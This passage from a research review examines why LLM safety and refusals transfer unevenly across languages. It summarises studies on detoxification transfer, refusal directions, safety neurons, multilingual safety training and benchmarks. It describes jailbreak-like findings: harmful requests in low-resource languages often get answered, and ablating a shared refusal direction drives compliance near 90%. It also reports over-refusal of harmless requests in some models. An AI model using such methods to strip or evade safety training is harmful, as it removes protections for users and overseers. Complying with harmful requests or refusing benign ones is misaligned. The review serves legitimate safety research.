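Suppose that two languages have 2 billion tokens each, and that each has one neighbour with 100 billion tokens. The first language is close to its neighbour and has a transfer weight of 0.05. The second is more distant from its neighbour and has a weight of 0.005. If there is no repetition and all other text is ignored, their effective exposures are

first language: 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7 billion tokens

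second language: 2 + 0.005 × 100 = 2.5 billion tokens

The two languages have the same token count, and the same share if they are in the same corpus, but the first has nearly three times the effective exposure. The developer could make up the difference by adding 4.5 billion tokens of new text in the second language. Repeating the old text wouldn't be enough if λ were 0.5, as in the earlier example, because the 2 billion unique tokens could never count for more than 6 billion. Transfer from the neighbouring language would bring the total to at most 6.5 billion.

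The effect on loss would be smaller than the effect on exposure. With a β of 0.3, one of the values Longpre and colleagues found for Swahili, the formula's data term would be about 27% lower for the first language than for the second.

The example also shows that an error in the transfer weight is the most likely way for a forecast to go wrong. If the first language's true weight were 0.025, its exposure would drop from 7 to 4.5 billion, whereas overestimating its own text by a quarter would change the result by less than half a billion. The transfer weight is also much harder to estimate than the token count. However, weights may carry over between model sizes. Cao and colleagues estimated transfer among six languages in models with 50 million and 243 million parameters, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.989, even excluding each language's effect on itself. Both models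 are tiny by current standards, though.

### From loss to safety

All of this is about predicting text. The idea that the same kind of transfer could predict safety goes back to *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024), which studied detoxification, or training a model not to produce insults, slurs and other abusive text.

They trained mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 24,600 pairs of continuations, all in English, to favour the non-toxic one in each pair over the toxic one. Before and after the training, they gave the model sentence openings in 17 languages, chosen to draw out toxic text, and generated 25 short continuations of each. The share of openings with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

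The result held for five other models, but less strongly for the larger ones. In Llama 3 8B, the rate fell from 64.2% to 20.1%, and in Aya 23 8B from 56.8% to 23.2%. Li and colleagues think the effect was weaker because, to save computing power, they adjusted less than 2% of the parameters in the 7B and 8B models. Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, also became less toxic in other languages.

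The researchers examined mGPT to find out why English training had worked in so many languages. They identified 36 of its 196,608 neurons (units that respond to particular patterns in the text) that made toxic words more likely. These neurons responded to toxic openings in many languages, and some of them promoted words with similar meanings in several languages. Turning the 36 neurons down by hand cut average toxicity over the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, on a scale from 0 to 1. The English training had weakened the same neurons, so it reduced toxicity in every language for which the model used them.

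### Sentence retrieval as a predictor

If English training works through shared machinery, it should work best in languages that the model represents similarly to English. Li and colleagues tested this with sentence retrieval. They recorded the model's internal representations of 200 sentences and their translations, then checked how often the closest English sentence was the correct translation. A high score means the model represents the same meaning similarly in both languages.

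Retrieval accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity, measured by the most toxic of the 25 continuations. It therefore accounted for about half of the variation between languages (0.73² ≈ 0.53). Seven Romance and Germanic languages, including Spanish, Dutch and Swedish, had the highest accuracy and the largest falls. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest falls.

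This test is useful to forecasters because it doesn't require the training mixture, which developers seldom publish. Anyone with access to the model's internals and a few hundred translated sentences can run it before safety training begins. It also measures the result of transfer directly, so forecasters don't have to estimate a weight for every pair of languages.

But the correlation doesn't show that closeness to English caused the larger falls, because the four languages with the smallest falls also had the fewest tokens in mGPT's pretraining data. A low token count could lead to poor representations, which would both lower retrieval accuracy and weaken the effect of the English training. Czech is Indo-European, like English, and uses the Latin alphabet, yet its fall was small, like those of Korean and Arabic. This suggests that the amount of text matters more than kinship or script,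 although Czech is only one language.

The study also included no low-resource languages, because the toxicity-scoring software didn't support any. Retrieval may work as a predictor only among languages that a model handles fairly well.

### Why detoxification transferred when refusal often did not

The result was surprising at the time because earlier studies had found that refusals learned in English carried over poorly, even to Chinese, which has plenty of text.

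One likely reason is that detoxification is easier to transfer than refusal. A model mainly has to stop producing certain kinds of words to avoid abusive text, and in mGPT the same few neurons promoted those words in many languages. Refusal requires the model to recognise the harm in a request, and a polite request for dangerous instructions may contain no toxic words.

The scoring also favours detoxification. Nonsense output passes a toxicity test, but in many refusal tests it is scored as a failure to refuse. Fluency got worse in Li and colleagues' experiment, where perplexity, a measure of how unlikely text is according to another language model, rose from 18.7 to 23.7 for mGPT. The increase is too small to explain the whole drop in toxicity, but in languages the model handles less well, lost fluency could make the transfer look better than it was.

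The training method also matters. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) used English examples to edit selected parts of models directly, and for most models the improvement did not carry over well to other languages. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) had more success with ordinary training on examples. A fraction of the data was enough to reduce toxicity across languages, especially between languages the model represented similarly, which fits the retrieval result. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concluded that safety transfers unreliably between languages and that English methods routinely do worse in low-resource languages. Li and colleagues' result therefore looks like a favourable case.

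Refusals can also transfer well across languages in the right conditions, so the contrast between the two tasks is easy to overstate. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* used 2,889 English examples of refusing to train two Llama models that other developers had modified to remove refusals. Across 12 European languages, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 59.4% to 2.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67.9% to 5.1% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

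These models had learned to refuse once before, so the English training may have partly restored their earlier refusals. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original 8-billion-parameter model, with its refusals intact, answered 33.7% of the Slovenian requests harmfully, while the retrained one answered 2.1% harmfully. The transfer was probably easier, though, because the test requests came from the same process as the training examples and covered the same kinds of crime.

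After the English training, the larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian requests and 13.5% of the Slovak ones, but only 3.2% of the Czech ones and 2.1% of the Polish ones. All four are Slavic languages written in the Latin alphabet, and Czech and Polish have much more text online, so these results fit a combination of token count and transfer. The results for Latvian (7.5%) and Lithuanian (8.2%) fit less well, because these Baltic languages have little text and no large relatives, yet the model was safer in both than in Slovak. The smaller model was safer than the larger one in all six languages, which neither token counts nor kinship would predict.

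Studies of models' internals suggest why refusals might weaken in low-resource languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) identified the neurons most involved in safe behaviour in each language and measured how much the sets overlapped. High-resource languages shared many of these neurons, while low-resource languages shared fewer, both with high-resource languages and with each other. A related result is that refusal depends on a similar internal signal in 14 languages, though *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) qualifies this for some models.

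### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

The most suggestive evidence on low-resource languages comes from *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026). Ivanova translated a set of harmful requests into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and gave them to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, with English and Yoruba for comparison. The model complied with 24.7% of the requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

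Belarusian has about five million native speakers, fewer than Tajik, but it is closely related to Russian and uses the same alphabet. A model trained on a lot of Russian should recognise much of a Belarusian request. Bashkir also uses Cyrillic and has borrowed many words from Russian, but it is a Turkic language with a very different grammar.

Tajik is so close to Persian that speakers of one can largely understand the other, and Persian has a lot of text online. But Persian uses the Arabic script and Tajik uses Cyrillic. If sharing a script matters more than sharing a language family, as Longpre and colleagues found for loss, Persian text may do little for Tajik. A forecast based only on how closely languages are related would have predicted a result for Tajik much closer to Belarusian's.

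However, Belarusian probably also has more text of its own. Alibaba hasn't published the language mixture for Qwen2.5, but the corpus in *ATLAS* gives a rough idea of how much text exists. *ATLAS* samples most large languages at the same rate, 1.42%, and uses lower rates for languages that would otherwise need too much repetition.

| Language | Complied | Safety gap | Sampling rate in the *ATLAS* corpus |
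|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0 | 5% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.21 | 1.42% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.60 | 0.06% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.87 | 0.09% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.92 | 0.43% |

Belarusian reaches the full sampling rate, so its own text could explain its lead without transfer from Russian. The other three languages rank in the opposite order from what their amounts of text would suggest. Tajik has about seven times the sampling rate of Yoruba, but the model refused far more often in Yoruba. Token count alone therefore can't explain the whole pattern. Transfer doesn't obviously explain it either, since Yoruba has no related language with a large amount of text, although it shares the Latin alphabet with English.

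Several features of the test make the exact figures uncertain. Ivanova counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, so the 92.0% for Tajik includes any cases in which the model was confused. An automated judge identified the refusals, and it may have handled the target languages badly. Google's software produced the translations. Ivanova, who isn't a native speaker of any of the three target languages, checked them using Russian, Turkish and Persian, and this check was weakest for Bashkir. The test also covered only one model, and the earlier Somali results show how much models can differ in a single language.

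Researchers could measure the effect of Russian text on a model's Belarusian separately from the effect of Belarusian text. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* already reports results for small models trained on a set of mainly Slavic and Cyrillic-script languages, with either English or Russian as the dominant language. When the dominant language made up half the corpus or less, English and Russian lowered loss in the other languages about equally. At 60% or more, when the other languages had little text left, Russian lowered it slightly more.

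In the runs with 50% English, Belarusian had 1.9 billion tokens and Tajik had 1.7 billion, so the two languages had similar amounts of text. If these models received the same English safety training, the transfer view implies that they would refuse more often in Belarusian than in Tajik, and that this gap would be larger in the runs where Russian was dominant.

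## The view that the gap arises in safety training

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may not have recognised the harm, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. The answer can look the same in both cases, so measuring the refusal rate doesn't show which occurred. According to the views described so far, the gap arises in pretraining, which would mainly leave models unable to recognise harm. Other researchers think that models often recognise harm in poorly covered languages but never learned to refuse in those languages, because nearly all of their safety training was in English and a few other large languages.

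If this view is right, a model that fails to refuse a harmful request should still show signs of the harm in its internal activity. Safety training in the neglected languages should also close much of the gap, even if pretraining stays the same.

### How a harmfulness score works

As a model reads a request, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers record the activations at the last token, when the model has read the whole request and is about to answer. They average these activations over a set of harmful requests and, separately, over a set of harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a direction that points from harmless towards harmful.

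Write μ_H and μ_N for the averages over harmful and harmless requests, and h(x) for the activations that request x produces. Then

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

harmfulness score of x = h(x) · v

Dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

Suppose a layer had only two activations instead of thousands. If harmful English requests average (5, 1) and harmless ones average (1, −2), the difference is (4, 3) and its length is 5, so v is (0.8, 0.6). The average harmful request scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6, and the average harmless one scores −0.4. A cutoff halfway between them would be 2.1.

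Suppose that in another language harmful requests average (2, 0) and harmless ones average (−1, 0), which gives scores of 1.6 and −0.8. The two groups are still well apart, and a cutoff of 0.4 would separate them. But a model that refuses only requests scoring above 2.1 would answer the typical harmful request.

Researchers use the AUC to measure how well scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones without choosing a cutoff. The AUC is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

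A high AUC shows that the score tracks harm, but the model may not use that information. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activations while the model runs. Removing the component along v sets every request's score to zero. If the model then stops refusing, its refusals depended on that direction. Researchers can also add a multiple of v, which raises every score. If the model then refuses harmful requests it used to answer, low scores were at least part of the reason it answered them.

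### Refusals and scores in 23 languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) make the fullest use of these methods on low-resource languages in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They gave three open models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages, translated with Google Translate. They sorted the languages into the usual Common Crawl tiers, with Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba in the low-resource group.

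| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Harmless requests refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

An automated judge identified the refusals. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 92.5% of 600 answers in low-resource languages. Most of its mistakes were answers wrongly counted as refusals, so the true refusal rates in those languages are probably a little lower.

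Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, its best result in the low-resource group, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones, so it was hardly distinguishing between the two. This may help explain why a larger Qwen 2.5 model in Ivanova's test refused more often in Yoruba than in Tajik, even though Tajik has more text.

Aziz and colleagues then computed a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests in those languages to almost zero in Qwen and to below 15% in Gemma and Llama, so the models' refusals depended on it.

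The same direction also separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, and even the lowest values were far above chance. In several cases, a model had a high AUC in a language where it seldom refused.

As in the two-number example, harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so they were less likely to reach the range in which the models usually refuse. When Aziz and colleagues raised the scores in Qwen, many refusals returned, and the low-resource languages needed a larger increase than the others.

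### Recalibrating with a few examples

If the scores have only shifted, a new cutoff should make them useful again. A cutoff chosen on high-resource languages often worked poorly in low-resource ones, especially for Qwen and Llama. One or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language were often enough to improve the cutoff. Computing a new direction from the same few examples usually worked less well than keeping the high-resource direction and moving the cutoff.

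The researchers then used a slightly more complex classifier, based on ten directions, to control the models' behaviour. When it judged a request harmful, the software added the harmfulness direction, and when it judged the request harmless, the software removed it. Across the six low-resource languages, this had the following effect:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
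| Unmodified models | 43.9% | 9.8% |
| Classifier using high-resource examples only | 54.5% | 10.1% |
| With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language | 67.2% | 12.7% |

Nobody changed the models' parameters, so much of the information needed for those extra refusals must already have been in them. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same. Llama was an exception to the second row. With examples from high-resource languages alone, it became less selective, and it improved only when the classifier's examples included the target language.

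About a third of the harmful requests still got no refusal. In Gemma, the classifier had failed to detect the harm in 94% of these cases. In Qwen, it had detected the harm in 68% of them, but the model did not refuse even after the software added the direction. The worst case was Amharic, where the classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of the harmful requests. For 52.1% of all harmful Amharic requests, the label was correct and Qwen still did not refuse, so low scores can't be the whole problem. Qwen may know too little Amharic to produce a clear refusal. The study didn't count confused answers separately, so some of the answers that weren't refusals may have been too confused to be of use to anyone.

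### Does a high score mean that the model recognises harm?

The harmful requests came from collections of attack prompts and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so the two groups differ in topic and vocabulary as well as harm. A direction that separates them could partly reflect words for weapons and crime rather than harm.

Aziz and colleagues tested their classifiers on other requests, including a benchmark in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers had written or edited. The best classifier for Gemma reached 90% accuracy, averaged over harmful and harmless requests, and the best for Llama reached 71%. The harmless requests in this test, however, came from the original general set. The classifiers did worst on privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots, where the harm is less obvious from the wording. Models may therefore detect blatant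 harm in many languages but miss subtler harm, such as the harm in the antifreeze example from *All Languages Matter*.

It is also unclear whether the direction represents harm or refusal. The researchers computed it from languages in which the models refuse most harmful requests, so the difference between the averages includes whatever happens inside a model when it is about to refuse. A lower score in Khmer could mean that the model represents the request as less harmful, or only that it is less likely to refuse.

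### Refusal directions shared across languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explicitly treated the direction as one of refusal. They calculated it in much the same way, but kept only the harmful requests that a model showed signs of refusing. Their dataset covered 14 languages, and Aziz and colleagues later extended it to 23.

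Removing a direction computed only from English requests made models comply with far more harmful requests in all the other languages. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai requests had the same effect in the three models tested, bringing compliance close to or above 90% in most languages. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57% of harmful requests, removing the English direction raised compliance to 87%. Gemma's refusals in Yoruba must therefore have relied largely on the same direction as its refusals in English.

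This supports the safety training view in one respect. A model that learns to refuse in English doesn't seem to need a separate mechanism for Yoruba. Requests in Yoruba activate the same mechanism, but too weakly to make the model refuse.

Unlike Aziz and colleagues, though, the researchers attribute the weakness to a failure of recognition, because they found that models often separate harmful from harmless requests poorly outside English. Both findings can be true of the same models. The scores for harmful and harmless requests can move closer together, which weakens the signal for refusal, while most harmful requests still score higher than most harmless ones. The disagreement is then about whether the remaining separation is good enough for safety training to build on, and the few-example results suggest that it often is.

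The two studies also differ on the size of the gap. Both tested Gemma on the same 572 harmful requests in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues classified 56.6% of the answers as compliance, which leaves at most 43.4% for refusals, while Aziz and colleagues counted 66.6% as refusals. The studies used different judges, which is the most likely reason for the difference of more than 20 percentage points.

### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

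A third study, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), found much less separation. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions in four African languages, then wrote a second version of each question that fitted local idiom and culture.

For each language, the researchers measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests were along the English refusal direction, as a percentage of the distance in English. A value of 100% would mean that the model separated them as strongly as in English. These are the results for the literal translations:

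| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the 12 values are below 10%, and half are negative, meaning harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones. The locally adapted versions gave similar results.

This is hard to reconcile with the high AUCs that Aziz and colleagues report, since both studies include Amharic and Swahili and use almost the same layer of a Qwen 2.5 model. But Aziz and colleagues used different requests and a direction based on ten languages instead of English alone. Amharic may also be a special case, because these models break its script into many small fragments, and the last fragment of a question may contain little information about the whole.

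Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the harmful ideas but don't connect them to refusal. Their main evidence is that literal and locally adapted questions shifted the activations in nearly the same direction. This shows that the models treat the two versions alike, but not that they recognise harm in either. The team also measured both shifts from the same set of harmless requests, which makes the shifts look more alike. On these figures, poor recognition of harm explains the gap at least as well.

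One of the researchers' examples supports their view better. Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it had clearly understood the request. In other responses, the models often repeated themselves or switched languages. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational.

### Adding languages to safety training

A more direct test of the view is to keep the same pretrained model and change which languages its safety training covers. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Transfers Safety?*, after looking for what they call safety neurons. These are small parts of a model's attention layers (which pass information between tokens) that matter a lot when the model processes harmful requests but not ordinary ones.

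The researchers identified these neurons separately for each language. Switching them off in Qwen3 8B raised the rate of harmful answers from 15.6% to 41.5% on one benchmark, while switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. The model tended to be safer in languages that shared more safety neurons with English. Switching off only the shared neurons raised the rate of harmful answers outside English from 18.1% to 27.6%, a smaller rise, so other neurons probably matter too.

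Zhang and colleagues then trained only the English safety neurons on about 800 harmful requests with refusals. In one version they used high-resource data alone, and in the other they added translations into less-resourced languages. The rates of harmful answers on MultiJail were:

| Model | Before | High-resource data only | With translations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9% | 23.5% | 1.6% |
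| Qwen3 8B | 19.9% | 21.7% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 11.0% | 2.2% |

Training on high-resource data alone helped Llama a lot but made Gemma worse, and on a second benchmark Gemma's rate rose from 7.8% to 42.9%. This is a strange effect for refusal training, which may have disrupted something else in the model. Adding the translations made all three models safer than they were at the start.

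Adding languages to the training also reduced harmful answers in languages that were still left out. Llama's rate of harmful answers in Bengali was 65.7% on one benchmark and 72.9% on the other. Training that included other languages but not Bengali reduced these rates to 12.8% and 15.2%. With Bengali included, they fell to 6.0% and 0.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from transfer from other languages, and including Bengali eliminated many of the harmful answers that remained.

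### Forty-three trained languages and 16 held out

The template study by Neuwinger and colleagues tests this on a larger scale. They built their safety data by replacing the harmful words in English requests with blanks, translating these templates, and filling the blanks in each language. They also filled the same blanks with innocent words to make matching harmless requests, which they used to check whether a model had just started to refuse everything.

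They trained finished models on this data in English and 43 other languages, then tested them on 16 more that the data didn't cover. These are the average rates of harmful answers to translated HarmBench requests:

| Model | 43 trained languages, before | After | 16 held-out languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
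| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

The held-out languages improved almost as much as the trained ones. Bosnian and Galician were easy tests because they are very close to Croatian and Portuguese, which were in the training data. But Georgian and Basque have no close relatives there, and Apertus's rate of harmful answers still fell from 13.7% to 1.3% in Georgian and to 1.7% in Basque. Hausa and Zulu remained exceptions.

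Apertus and Llama improved mostly because they got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. After the training, Apertus refused fewer of the matching harmless requests outside English (6.3%, down from 10.3%), and Llama refused only slightly more (5.3%, up from 4.5%). Olmo's refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%, so part of its apparent improvement came from refusing more requests in general.

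These results are strong evidence that safety training can close most of the gap in many languages without any change to pretraining. They are weaker evidence about what caused the gap, because extra safety training might make up for poor pretraining. Still, a forecast based only on these models' pretraining mixture would have been the same before and after the safety training, so it would have been badly wrong at least once.

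### Harmless fine-tuning can undo it

Later training can also make a model less safe, even if the new examples have nothing to do with safety. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 ordinary requests and answers in English, translated them into eight other languages, and trained six small models on one language at a time. They then gave each model 440 harmful requests in English and in the language it had just been trained on.

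The effects were large and hard to predict. This is how often three of the models complied with harmful requests before and after training on the Hindi version:

| Model | English requests, before | After | Hindi requests, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

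Qwen's drop in compliance with harmful requests may reflect damage to the model, since it also complied less often with harmless ones. A larger Gemma model barely changed on English requests after English training, but after Portuguese training it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese. A developer who tested only in English could easily have missed this increase.

Changes in safety had little to do with changes in general ability, and they didn't follow the amount of text in each language in any simple way. Hawkins and colleagues calculated 12 correlations between a language's resource level and the change in compliance, and only two were statistically significant. Both were positive, meaning that safety worsened more in better-resourced languages, and both were for 1-billion-parameter models tested in the language of the new training. With nine languages and 12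 tests, these two results could partly be chance.

The internal measurements were no easier to use for prediction. In five of the six models, English training moved the harmfulness direction further than training in most other languages, yet it often changed compliance the least. The size of the internal shift alone is therefore a poor guide to how much safety a model has lost.

The study used small models, which are probably easier to disturb than large ones. Even so, a forecast made when a developer releases a model may be wrong after someone else fine-tunes it.

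### The argument that pretraining still sets the limit

Critics of this view accept that models refuse less in languages that received little or no safety training, but argue that more of it won't help much if the model is very weak in the language. The early evidence for this comes from *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024).

The researchers first tested GPT-4, which gave harmful answers at most 2% of the time in nine high-resource languages and between 25% and 38% in the low-resource ones. These percentages leave out irrelevant answers. They then took the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B and trained it on safety data in five high-resource and five low-resource languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. They tried direct training on examples and reinforcement learning with a reward model, a second model that scores answers. They also tested Meta's own safety-trained version.

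| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| Trained on examples | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| Reinforcement learning added | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |
| Meta's version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 points |

Both sides can cite this table. The gap hardly existed before safety training and appeared during it, as the safety training view predicts. But the researchers trained the model on translated safety data in all ten languages, and it still learned much less in the low-resource ones. They concluded that the bottleneck was in pretraining. The small initial gap doesn't count against this conclusion, because a model that hasn't yet learned to refuse in any language can't show a large gap between them.

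Part of the gap also comes from how Shen and colleagues counted. Meta's version gave a relevant answer 90.8% of the time in the high-resource languages but only 36.8% of the time in the low-resource ones. Multiplying the averages gives a rough rate of harmful answers to all harmful requests, which is higher in the high-resource languages (32%) than in the low-resource ones (21%). Machine translation into languages like Kamba may also have produced poor training data, which would make safety training look less effective than it could be.

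### Reward models near chance

A more specific version of the argument concerns reward models, which have to score the better of two answers higher. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models are 49 to 50% accurate in low-resource languages, about the same as guessing. Reinforcement learning would then reward good and bad answers almost at random, and adding more of it wouldn't help.

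In their slides for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Lucas and colleagues put this figure between a modest gap before safety training and a much wider one afterwards. They trace the problem to pretraining and want developers to build safety in at that stage.

This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the paper reviews 207 studies without running new experiments and takes its main figures on harmful answers from Shen and colleagues. The reward model figure may come from the same source, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Bad reward models also can't explain the whole gap, because a gap of 13 points appeared in the Llama 2 experiment after training on examples alone, which involved no reward model. Neuwinger and colleagues didn't need a separate reward model either, because they trained on examples and then directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

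The newer results show at least that Shen and colleagues' finding doesn't hold for every model. In the template study, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 16.8% of the Swahili requests before the new safety training and 2.6% afterwards, while refusing harmless requests almost exactly as often as before. Better pretraining since Llama 2 may have made this possible. That would support the idea that pretraining sets a limit, but it would also show that many current models can still improve before reaching it.

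### Amharic in Apertus and Olmo

Each side struggles to explain one of the Amharic results from the template study. Apertus 8B originally gave harmful answers to 31.8% of the Amharic requests, its worst result in any language. After the new safety training, the rate was 1.3%, and the model refused only 4.3% of the harmless requests. The drop is hard to explain if pretraining caused the original failure, because the pretraining stayed the same.

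Neuwinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on the same safety data, which included Amharic. Its rate of harmful answers in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, and it refused none of the harmless requests. A lack of safety training in Amharic can't explain this rise. Like the larger Olmo model, it may at first have been too weak in Amharic to give useful answers. The safety data also contained helpful answers to harmless requests, so the training may have taught it to answer in Amharic without teaching it which requests to refuse. Apertus, which is more multilingual, probably had far more Amharic in its pretraining data.

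## The view that much of the gap comes from models and tests

In the template study, the same safety data made one model much safer in Amharic and another much less safe. Sceptics argue that the choice of model usually matters more than the language of the request, and that flaws in the tests create part of the measured gap.

In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), safety scores varied more between models than between languages. The benchmark compares 14 models on English requests and on a larger sample in four languages, a quarter of which is English. On a scale from 0 to 1, the English scores ranged from 0.20 for Mistral Large to 1.00 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both of which also scored 1.00 on the larger sample. The other 12 models scored an average of only 0.03 lower on the larger sample. Because that sample includes English, the average difference between English and the other three languages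 is about a third bigger. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53, which implies a score of about 0.49 in the other three languages.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for this view in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (They are a different group from the one that studied safety neurons.) They gave the 315 MultiJail requests to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek in ten languages. They ran most models at four levels of randomness in word choice, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, producing 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 judged the answers, and two human evaluators agreed with its safe-or-unsafe verdicts on 93% and 97% of a sample of 300.

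The researchers analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It uses pupils' answers to estimate both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. Here the models are the pupils, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when x is 0, more when x is positive and less when x is negative.

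| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's general robustness to harmful requests |
| δ | How much more or less robust this model is in this language |
| β | The difficulty of the request in English |
| γ | The general difficulty of the language |
| τ | The extra difficulty of this request in this language |
| α | How sharply the request separates robust models from weak ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose a model has a robustness of 2, a request has a difficulty of 0.5, and α is 1. The expression in square brackets is 1.5 in English, so the model answers safely 82% of the time. Now suppose the model is slightly less robust in another language (δ = −0.3) and that language is slightly harder (γ = 0.2). The expression falls to 1.0, and the probability of a safe answer to 73%. If this request is also unusually hard in that language (τ = 1.5), the expression falls to −0.5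 and the probability to 38%. Most of the drop from 82% to 38% then comes from a problem with one request, which could be a bad translation.

The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to a language's difficulty and subtracting 1 from every τ in that language gives the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests that behaved most similarly across languages and assumed that τ was close to zero for them. This worked well in simulations where equal numbers of requests were harder and easier in other languages. But when 40% of the requests were harder and none were easier, 34% of the 40 chosen requests were unsuitable, hardly better than a random choice. The split between language and request would therefore be unreliable if poor coverage made many individual requests harder.

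### English as the least safe language

Zhang and colleagues also counted unsafe answers directly, which doesn't depend on that split. In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model answered unsafely more often in English than in any other language. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, but the proportion was about the same when the researchers counted each model once, with six of the 16 least safe in English.

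Misunderstood requests could explain this pattern, so the researchers checked the Grok family, where they thought misunderstanding was most likely. They asked another model to identify Grok answers that showed misunderstanding, then recalculated the rates without those answers and without requests that xAI's service had blocked.

| Grok models | English | Javanese | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
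| Unsafe answers | 22.0% | 15.4% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Misunderstood | 0.6% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Unsafe answers, corrected | 22.3% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 12.5% |

The correction changed each rate by less than one percentage point. But an answer counted as a misunderstanding only if the model said it couldn't read the language, replied in an unrelated language, or clearly missed the topic. A confused answer that stayed roughly on topic therefore counted as understood.

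Whether the model reasoned before answering mattered more than the language did. The Grok models that didn't reason first gave unsafe answers 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for those that did.

The researchers repeated the test on XSafety with 53 of the configurations, and again 22 were least safe in English. Eight Grok configurations had dropped out of this group and eight GPT configurations had joined it. The reversal therefore isn't specific to MultiJail, but a model's least safe language can change from one benchmark to another.

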